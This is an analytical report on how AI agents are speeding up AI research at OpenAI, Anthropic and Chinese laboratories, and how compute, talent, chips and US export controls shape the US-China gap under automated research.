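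The 46 percent success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, so it is not the share of research that agents do. Researchers presumably keep the tasks that they expect an agent to get wrong. Another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome was unclear. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's compute had grown too, so agents don't explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the steps that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

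### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Agents could finish many more tasks without making the next model much better. The best evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

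METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

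Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The evaluators were probably not just finding what they had expected, because the result apparently surprised METR's own team (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

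According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts how well it applies to messier work.

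If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that training methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of the methods used to train it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. If they supplied half of the progress before, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

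Better methods require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With the same experiment compute, a twofold speed-up takes four times as much effective labour, and a threefold speed-up takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Both numbers are very uncertain, because Cotra's depends on the assumption of equal weights and the staff reports are impressions.

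Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's results show that the company had already crossed it.

### Choosing which experiments to run

OpenAI's task counts and METR's index reveal little about research taste, the skill that people expect AI to learn last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it by giving models eight new research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. For each problem, the model proposed an experiment, and a separate AI agent coded it and ran it on a single Nvidia H100. The model then read the results and proposed another experiment, until it had used 40 hours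 of chip time or five days had passed. The same agent did the coding in every run, so a model could not score well simply by being a better programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

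Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so models now reach a good answer much faster. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating.

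None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified included a truly new component. The human experts did not invent anything either. Like the better models, they mostly combined published methods, so the test shows little about whether people or models are more original. The experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

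The test does not include choosing which problem to work on, and its problems are far smaller than a real laboratory's. They also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The 2.3 multiplier is therefore good evidence that a model can run a well-defined series of small experiments efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it could direct a laboratory's research.

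### The cost in chips

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. In mid-August, the median researcher still spent only about $600 a day on them, while the top tenth of users each spent more than $7,000. By OpenAI's November report, the median had reached $2,400 at customer prices. This fourfold rise is close to the monthly doubling that Emberson found in the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

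At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, $2,400 a day would rent 40 H100s around the clock for each researcher. The real number of chips is probably lower, since customer prices include the company's profit. The average across all researchers is probably higher than the median, because the heaviest users spend so much more. $2,400 is about two and a half times what Jaffe and Sherburn's experts would earn in an eight-hour day at $119 an hour.

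Agents still cost much less than people doing the same work. An average TasteVal run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a run by a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. At most $100 of the $282 went to chip time for the experiments, and the rest went to inference. Experiments would make up a much larger share of the cost in a large laboratory, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips.

A laboratory can also spend more on inference to get more from its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It started to predict outcomes and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38 percent, though the range of uncertainty included no gain, and its total cost rose by 53 percent.

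### Chinese views of self-improvement

American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by taking over coding and then research. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, written for ChinaTalk, many Chinese scientists expect a slower process in which a model must also learn by acting in the physical world. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

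Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing developer Z.ai, has described how a model might learn by acting through a robot. Developers would first build a model that understands both images and language and can predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. They would then connect it to a robot, and the model would act, learn from what happens, and try again. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI needs this kind of experience because written data contains only what people have already expressed.

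Qian thinks the shortage of chips helps explain why this idea appeals to Chinese companies. They start at a serious disadvantage if the first country to automate coding and research wins. But if AI has to learn from robots, China's factories become an asset and its chipmakers have more time to catch up. The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang Bo, one of the most senior scientists to hold this view, began studying AI with a physical body in the 1980s, long before export controls.

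In its current Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government commits to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. The same passage encourages work on AI agents, AI in robots and groups of AI systems working together. It lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, which suggests the planners mean something more ambitious by AGI. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and the government's 2026 agenda puts more weight on getting AI into use. Qian expects officials support robotics mainly because China's workforce is shrinking.

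Chinese developers don't all agree on the physical route. Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots. Some also expect self-improvement soon. According to SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's MiMo models, said in March that it could be one to two years away, down from an earlier estimate of three to five.

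### What Chinese laboratories have automated

Whatever they believe about AGI, Chinese companies have the same practical reasons as American ones to automate their work. Qian reports that in February 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Anthropic said the share was above 80 percent for the code it was adding in May. The two companies may count differently, and MiniMax's own models may not have written the code. Even so, coding appears to be about as automated at MiniMax as at a leading American laboratory.

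The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast research is moving, because a laboratory can write far more code without getting better models. Other Chinese reports describe individual tasks. MiniMax says its M3 model took about a day to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, a job that might have taken a human team two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen team and researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University have reported similar work. These engineering results could help a laboratory get more from its chips, but they are reported by the developers themselves and cover tasks where a computer can easily check whether the new program is faster.

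The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, has gone further towards recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 it described a system that records how agents use tools and feeds those records back into training. It also said the system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. A count of designs doesn't show how many would improve a large model. Xu Weixian, an undergraduate AI researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, similarly warned in an interview with SendTech Times that AI may be producing ideas faster without proof that they solve anything meaningful.

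Neither the institute nor MiniMax called its work recursive self-improvement. Qian warns that analysts who search Chinese announcements for the term will underestimate what the laboratories are doing. OpenAI has counted its agents' tasks and spending, and METR has examined Anthropic from the inside, but nothing comparable seems to exist for a Chinese laboratory. TasteVal tested three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.3, but excluded them from its trend because they were not at the frontier.

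The most automated tasks at leading American laboratories, such as monitoring training runs, are probably at about 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Much of the coding is at 3, and choosing research directions is still near the bottom. Chinese laboratories may well have reached 3 in coding. Their progress on other tasks is much harder to judge, and the lack of published measurements is only weak evidence that they are behind.

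The amount of compute that agents need is a better reason to think that Chinese laboratories have automated less of their research. If a laboratory employed 1,000 researchers and each used as much AI as the median researcher at OpenAI, it would need the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s to run its agents. On Pilz and Khan's estimates, and counting a B300 as 2.5 H100s, that is about an eighth of the total compute of an average top-five Chinese developer, but little more than 1 percent of that of an average top-five American developer. A Chinese laboratory could use models that need less compute, but it would still have to take chips away from experiments, training or customers.

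## Does automation make compute count for more than talent?

Automation would probably make compute count for more. A laboratory that loses chips now runs fewer experiments but keeps its staff, whereas a laboratory that used copies of a model as researchers would lose researchers too, because the copies run on chips. The size of the effect depends on how much progress comes from extra researchers and how much from extra experiments, and the evidence on that is poor.

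### Losing four-fifths of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated how much algorithmic progress would slow if compute fell to a fifth of its current level. Like Cotra, he gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Doubling the speed by increasing one input alone takes four times as much of that input if its exponent is 0.5, and sixteen times as much if it is 0.25.

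If people do the research, less compute limits only the experiments, and progress slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Greenblatt also derived an exponent of 0.43 from survey answers used in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. That exponent gives a factor of 2.0, so Greenblatt settles on roughly 2.

Under full automation, the same cut also leaves the laboratory with a fifth as many AI researchers, though each remaining copy works as fast and as well as before. Losing copies does less harm than slowing them all down, because parallel researchers duplicate some work, while a faster one can build each result on the last. Greenblatt allows for this by taking the square root of the number of copies, so 100 times as many copies are worth the same as copies that work 10 times as fast. The exponent on the number of copies is therefore 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

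Compute now has an exponent of 0.5 through experiments and 0.25 through researchers, or 0.75 in total. A fivefold cut in compute therefore slows progress by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The survey answers give the same total, with 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for researchers. Greenblatt rounds the factor up to 3.5, partly because experiments may matter more once AI does all the thinking. A laboratory short of chips might also have to run its AI copies more slowly or use weaker ones.

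If Greenblatt is right, export controls would hurt an automated laboratory much more than one that relies on people. But the exponents are educated guesses about modest changes from today's conditions, and full automation would be a very large one.

### The United States and China in numbers

The same formula can compare two countries. Suppose the United States has 10 times as much compute as China, and China has 4 times as many equally good researchers. The researcher ratio is generous to China, because the AI Futures Project credits it with only twice as many new science and engineering doctorates as the United States, and its lead is smaller in the 2022 counts. Suppose also that both countries start with the same methods and use the same share of their chips for research.

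With human researchers, America's advantage in experiments multiplies its speed of progress by 10^0.5, or 3.2. China's advantage in people multiplies its speed by only 4^0.25, or 1.4, because a larger staff also duplicates work. American progress is therefore about 2.2 times as fast as China's.

With full automation, copies of a model do all the research, so China's extra people no longer help. The United States also has 10 times as many of these automated researchers as China, which speeds up its progress by another factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8. American progress is then 10^0.75 (about 5.6) times as fast as China's.

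Automation therefore multiplies the American speed advantage by 2.5 in this example. Most of the change comes from the automated researchers that American chips can run, and the rest from the loss of China's advantage in people. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | US speed advantage, human researchers | US speed advantage, full automation |
|---|---|---|
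| None | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Both countries have equal talent | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| US has 5 times the compute | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| US has twice the compute | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Researchers lose nothing by working in parallel | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Experiments have a weight of 0.75 and labour 0.25 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Experiments have a weight of 0.25 and labour 0.75 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

Talent matters little in the first column. China would need 100 times as many researchers as the United States to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Reducing the compute gap would help China far more than adding researchers. If China merged its top five developers, the average leading American developer would have about twice as much compute as the merged project. China's extra researchers could then make up the difference, but only while people did the research.

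The last two rows show that automation widens the American lead more when experiments matter less. If experiments drive most progress, American laboratories already have a large advantage, and extra AI researchers add little to it. The two countries are nearly level today if labour drives most progress, and automation then makes the United States four times as fast as China.

The type of compute also matters. Running copies of a model is inference, which depends on memory bandwidth, where America leads by 6.2 to 1. If that ratio sets the number of researchers and the 10 to 1 ratio sets the number of experiments, America's advantage under full automation falls slightly, from 5.6 to 5.0.

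Chinese laboratories may also have a smaller share of their chips free for research. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese AI developer named Lin says that daily demand from users takes up the vast majority of their compute, while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a hypothetical company report in which 64 percent of compute goes to making models more capable. If an American laboratory used that share and a Chinese one could spare only 20 percent, a tenfold lead in total compute would become a 32-fold lead in research compute. Under full automation, American progress would be about 13 times as fast. The Chinese laboratory could move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue.

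### How much is extra talent worth?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project answered critics who thought China's talent could make up for its lack of chips. It was not sure that China had better researchers than the United States, which recruits from the whole world, but assumed for the sake of argument that China might eventually have two to four times as much talent. It compared this with an extreme case from its model of automated research, in which AI expands the talent pool 1,000-fold and each AI researcher is as productive as the best human ones. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the laboratory has no additional compute to test the extra ideas. The group concluded that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent "barely even registers".

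The group's numbers suggest that a fourfold advantage in talent would noticeably speed progress. If a thousandfold increase in talent speeds progress 25-fold and returns are the same at every scale, the exponent on talent is about 0.47. A fourfold advantage would then make progress 1.9 times as fast. That probably overstates the effect of adding people, because some of the 25-fold gain comes from the AI researchers' quality. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.25, four times as many people would speed progress by about 40 percent. This is much less than the gain from a tenfold compute advantage, but it is not negligible.

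The estimate also depends on the scenario behind it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumed no growth in training compute and estimated a fivefold speed-up from an AI that could match the best human coder while working faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The AI Futures Project has since revised its approach in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Spending offers another way to estimate the value of talent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share that goes to each input roughly equals that input's exponent. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. That would give labour an exponent of about 0.14, although some of the compute probably serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading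 models. In all research and development, labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI research evidently depends on equipment much more than most research does.

This evidence supports the claim that compute counts for more than talent but weakens the claim that automation will change much. With a labour weight of 0.14 and the same allowance for duplicated work, American progress in the national example would already be 6.5 times as fast with human researchers. Full automation would raise that only to 8.5 times.

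In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, Parrack (2026) gives a lower estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research. The paper examines whether the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1 nationally, but at only 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, that 3.5-to-1 advantage would make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75, it would be 2.6 times as fast.

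If 3.5 times the compute gives an advantage of 1.9, the implied exponent is about 0.51. The most likely explanation is that Parrack applies the penalty for parallel work to experiments as well as researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, uses a formula of this kind, which combines labour with the other research inputs and then raises the total to a power below 1. An automated laboratory with 3.5 times as many researchers and 3.5 times as much experiment compute has 3.5 times the total effort, and raising 3.5 to a power of about 0.5 gives 1.9.

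Penalising parallel experiments makes sense, because researchers cannot use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. The penalty lowers the American advantage in the national example to 1.3 with human researchers and 3.2 with automated ones. Automation still multiplies the advantage by 2.5, so Parrack and Greenblatt disagree more about the value of compute in general than about the effect of automation.

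### Does a compute lead compound?

The calculations so far compare the two countries at one moment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the American advantage would grow over time. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, and so find more methods that make each of its chips more productive. When its models do the research, each improvement also gives it better or cheaper researchers. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It competes with those companies, so it would benefit commercially from these policies.

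ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. A country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers, including AI researchers, and the resulting growth and innovation strengthen its position further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise predicts that companies with more compute will be able to use more of the best models to speed up their own research, and that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

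Better methods can leave a larger laboratory's relative lead unchanged. Suppose engineers halve the computation needed to run each copy of an AI researcher. A laboratory with 100,000 chips for these copies can then run twice as many, but so can one with 10,000, and the ratio is still 10 to 1. The larger laboratory increases its relative lead only if it finds such improvements sooner, gets more from them or keeps them secret.

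Some methods help large laboratories more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that such methods could limit automated research, because a laboratory might need larger training runs to benefit from what its automated researchers discover, but it calls the evidence for this limit shaky.

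Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small. Davidson gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Estimates of algorithmic progress over many years could attribute gains to such a method when those gains depended on growing compute. But AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time.

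Davidson asks whether one laboratory can keep accelerating, but the example also suggests that a Chinese laboratory might lose little. If the benefit grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in scale, a laboratory with a tenth of the training compute would get a gain of about 3.1 instead of 4. Real methods could depend on scale much more or much less.

### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

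Greenblatt's formula also assumes that labour and experiments can partly replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula implies an elasticity of 1, which means that if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, laboratories respond by using 1 percent more compute per researcher.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, they are substitutes, and a laboratory with few chips could make up for much of the shortage by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. Below 1, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

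In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could test how much more of it the companies used per employee in response.

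When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in calculations, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But as the best models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. So they made a second estimate that counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run. This gave an elasticity of -0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

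The estimates conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout the period. If compute was getting cheaper, they seem to have been replacing labour with it, but if each useful experiment was getting more expensive, they probably spent more on experiments because they had no good alternative.

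Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, though a constant error would not matter. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. They later worked with Cunningham on a paper that calls their findings inconclusive.

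The conflict matters less for the size of the American advantage after full automation. If an American laboratory has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both divide their chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same way, the American laboratory has ten times as much of each. Its total research effort is then ten times as large, before any penalty for parallel work, whether the two are substitutes or complements.

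The elasticity matters much more while people do the research, because it determines how far China's researchers can make up for missing chips. If labour and compute are substitutes, the researchers can make up for much of the shortage, and China would lose an important advantage through automation. If they are complements and chips are scarce in both countries, extra people help little and automation changes less. An American laboratory might also have more chips than its staff can use well, and automation would then supply the researchers it lacks.

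Automation could also produce far more AI labour than a laboratory can run experiments for. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If ideas have to wait for chips, each additional copy of an AI system adds less than the one before. If labour and experiments are complements, very cheap AI labour would leave both countries short mainly of experiments, where the United States would keep its full lead.

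*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme version of this idea, in which compute is the only constraint on algorithmic progress. Extra researchers, human or AI, then make no difference, so automation cannot make compute count for more than it already does.

The need for new data could be another limit. Greenblatt expects a cut in compute to do less damage if progress depends on data from outside the laboratory, but doubts the difference would be big, because a laboratory with more compute can also run more copies of its AI to gather data. The limit would be stronger if the Chinese scientists who think AI must learn in the physical world are right, because a robot takes the same time to pick up an object however many chips its developer owns.

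### If people keep some of the work

Full automation may take a long time, and until then some tasks will still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more of the work AI can already do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

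Like the first effect, extra chips let a laboratory write more code and check more results, but they do not directly provide better judgement about what to try next. If that judgement is the main constraint, a tenfold lead in compute is worth much less than it would be under full automation. The lead becomes more valuable as models get good enough to take over the tasks people still do.

If AI did half of the researchers' work in the national example, measured by its weight in the formula, the United States would progress about 3.5 times as fast as China. The ratio is 2.2 with only human researchers and 5.6 with full automation. If the tasks are strong complements, the true ratio would depend more on the remaining human researchers.

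China would not necessarily benefit from a shortage of human judgement, because its main advantage is in engineers, not the exceptional researchers whose work AI will probably take over last. American laboratories can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Faster progress and a longer lag

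Even if American research were several times as fast, Chinese models would not necessarily fall further behind each year. The United States has had much more compute for years, yet its lead in late 2026 was only six to nine months, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency. If American research were always 2.2 times as fast as Chinese research, that lead would grow by more than a year every year.

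One reason is that the leader has to find harder ideas. The speeds in the national example apply only when both countries have equally good methods. As the American laboratory gets ahead, it uses up the easier improvements and slows down, while the Chinese laboratory still has those left to find. If both keep increasing their research effort at the same rate, their methods eventually improve at the same rate too, and the American laboratory stays a fixed distance ahead.

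Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of that distance. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. If that relationship holds, a laboratory with ten times the research effort would end up with methods about ten times as efficient, a lead of about two years at that rate. With human researchers, China's fourfold advantage in people would reduce the American lead in effort to 1.6 to 1, or only about five months. The calculation leaves out larger training runs, copied ideas and the extra gain from cheaper AI researchers. It also fails if automated research starts to accelerate without growth in people or compute, because the leader could then keep pulling away. Cunningham and colleagues think this acceleration has not started yet.

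Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project points out that companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's researchers, which helps explain why the leading companies stay within about a year of each other. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months. Some used several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI.

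Copying cannot close the whole gap. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory might need three months to train a model using a new method, even if it understood the method on the day of its release. American laboratories can also copy Chinese ideas, especially when Chinese companies publish their models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently cannot rely on other people's discoveries alone.

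Parrack warns that China could also eliminate much of an American lead by stealing a finished model. The stolen model would give a Chinese laboratory automated researchers as good as the American ones, but the laboratory would then progress more slowly because its chips would limit how many copies it could run.

If ideas keep spreading at the same pace, Chinese laboratories could stay six to nine months behind even as American research speeds up, but each month would contain more progress. If American models improved five times as fast as they do now, a six-month lag would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

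## Which chips would run AI researchers, and can China buy them?

A chip that is poor at training models can still be good at running them. Nvidia's H20 is much slower than the H200 at arithmetic, but it can generate text almost as fast. Chinese companies bought many H20s, and in 2026 they also bought some H200s. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling them H200s, and a new American rule had made it much harder for them to rent chips abroad.

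### Reading and writing

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the prompt, a step called prefill. The chip has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it on thousands of them. Fetching takes little time compared with calculating, so the speed of prefill depends on how fast the chip can calculate.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token, and it does only a couple of calculations with each weight. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits the speed of decode, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains.

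Companies reduce the waiting by serving many requests together, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. An H200 can combine about 200 requests before arithmetic becomes the limit, but an H20 can combine only about 37. The H20's slower arithmetic therefore matters more to a company that answers short questions from millions of people.

Long tasks again favour chips with high memory bandwidth. To produce each new token, the chip must fetch its stored notes on everything a copy of the model has read and written so far. These notes grow as an agent spends hours on an experiment and adds code, error messages and results. Copies working on different tasks usually cannot share their notes.

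Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of inference, although it is a form of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and for long tasks it can take more chip time than adjusting the weights.

### Four Nvidia chips

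The B30A is a cut-down version of the B300 that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), it would reportedly have one processor die and four stacks of memory, compared with the B300's two and eight. Its figures here are half the B300's.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (trillion 8-bit calculations a second) | 296 | 1,979 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
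| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Price | $11,500 to buy | $2.82 an hour to rent | About half a B300 | $5.16 an hour to rent |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing throughput but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. If a model with 70 billion one-byte weights served a single user at each chip's full speed, it would read a 100,000-token prompt in about 7 seconds on an H200 and 47 on an H20. Writing 1,000 tokens would take 15 seconds on the H200 and 18 on the H20.

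IFP describes the B30A as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, while the figures in the table give a factor of 7.6. IFP's figure is based on 4-bit calculations, which the newest chips do three times as fast as 8-bit ones. 4-bit numbers are less precise, and in December 2025 IFP knew of no company that used this extra speed at scale. The H200 cannot calculate in 4 bits, but it can store a model's weights that way, which halves the data it has to fetch.

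A laboratory can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so price matters as much as speed. IFP found that, per dollar, the H200 offers about as much bandwidth as the B300 and 70 percent as much throughput. A Chinese laboratory could build an H200 training cluster as powerful as an American B300 cluster for about 50 percent more. The B300's advantage is larger when a very big model has to answer quickly, because Nvidia can link 72 B300s closely together but only eight H200s. Industry experts told IFP that such work would typically cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s.

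### How many researchers could 100,000 chips run?

The answer depends on how much the AI researchers read. Suppose each one is a copy of a model with 100 billion weights, stored in one byte each, and writes 50 tokens a second around the clock. Twenty copies share each fetch of the weights, so each token a copy writes requires fetching 5 gigabytes for its share of the weights and another 5 for its own notes. Every token, read or written, takes 200 billion calculations. We also assume that chips reach half their advertised speeds.

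An H20 then moves 2 terabytes a second, which is enough to run four copies writing a total of 200 tokens a second. The last column of the table assumes that each copy also reads ten new tokens, such as a program's output, for every token it writes.

| 100,000 chips of this type | Copies that only write | Copies that also read |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 400,000 | 108,000 |
| H200 | 480,000 | 323,000 |
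| B30A | 400,000 | 295,000 |
| B300 | 800,000 | 590,000 |

The H200's advantage over the H20 grows from 1.2-fold to 3-fold when the copies read as well as write, because the H20 takes almost three times as long to read ten tokens as to write one. That is less than half of the 6.7-fold gap in throughput. A larger model would reduce all these numbers, and a chip with more memory could do better than the table suggests because more copies could share the weights. Running the copies would use all 100,000 chips, leaving none for experiments.

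The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's estimate have as much memory bandwidth as 1.25 million H200s. They could also free better chips for other work. A laboratory that ran 240,000 writing copies on 50,000 H200s could move them to 60,000 H20s and use the H200s for experiments. If the copies read as much as in the last column, freeing the same number of H200s would take about 150,000 H20s.

### The H20's ban and return

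American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of calculations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores 15,832, while the H20 scores 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the October 2023 rules. Those rules set no limit on a finished chip's memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could reduce the H20's calculation speed and keep its memory fast.

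The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

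Nvidia had a commercial interest in these sales. IFP estimates that it sold about 460,000 H20 chips for $5.25 billion in the first half of 2025. Supporters also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies see self-improving AI as another step in AI's normal development. On that view, a temporary lead in chips is worth less than lasting Chinese dependence on American technology.

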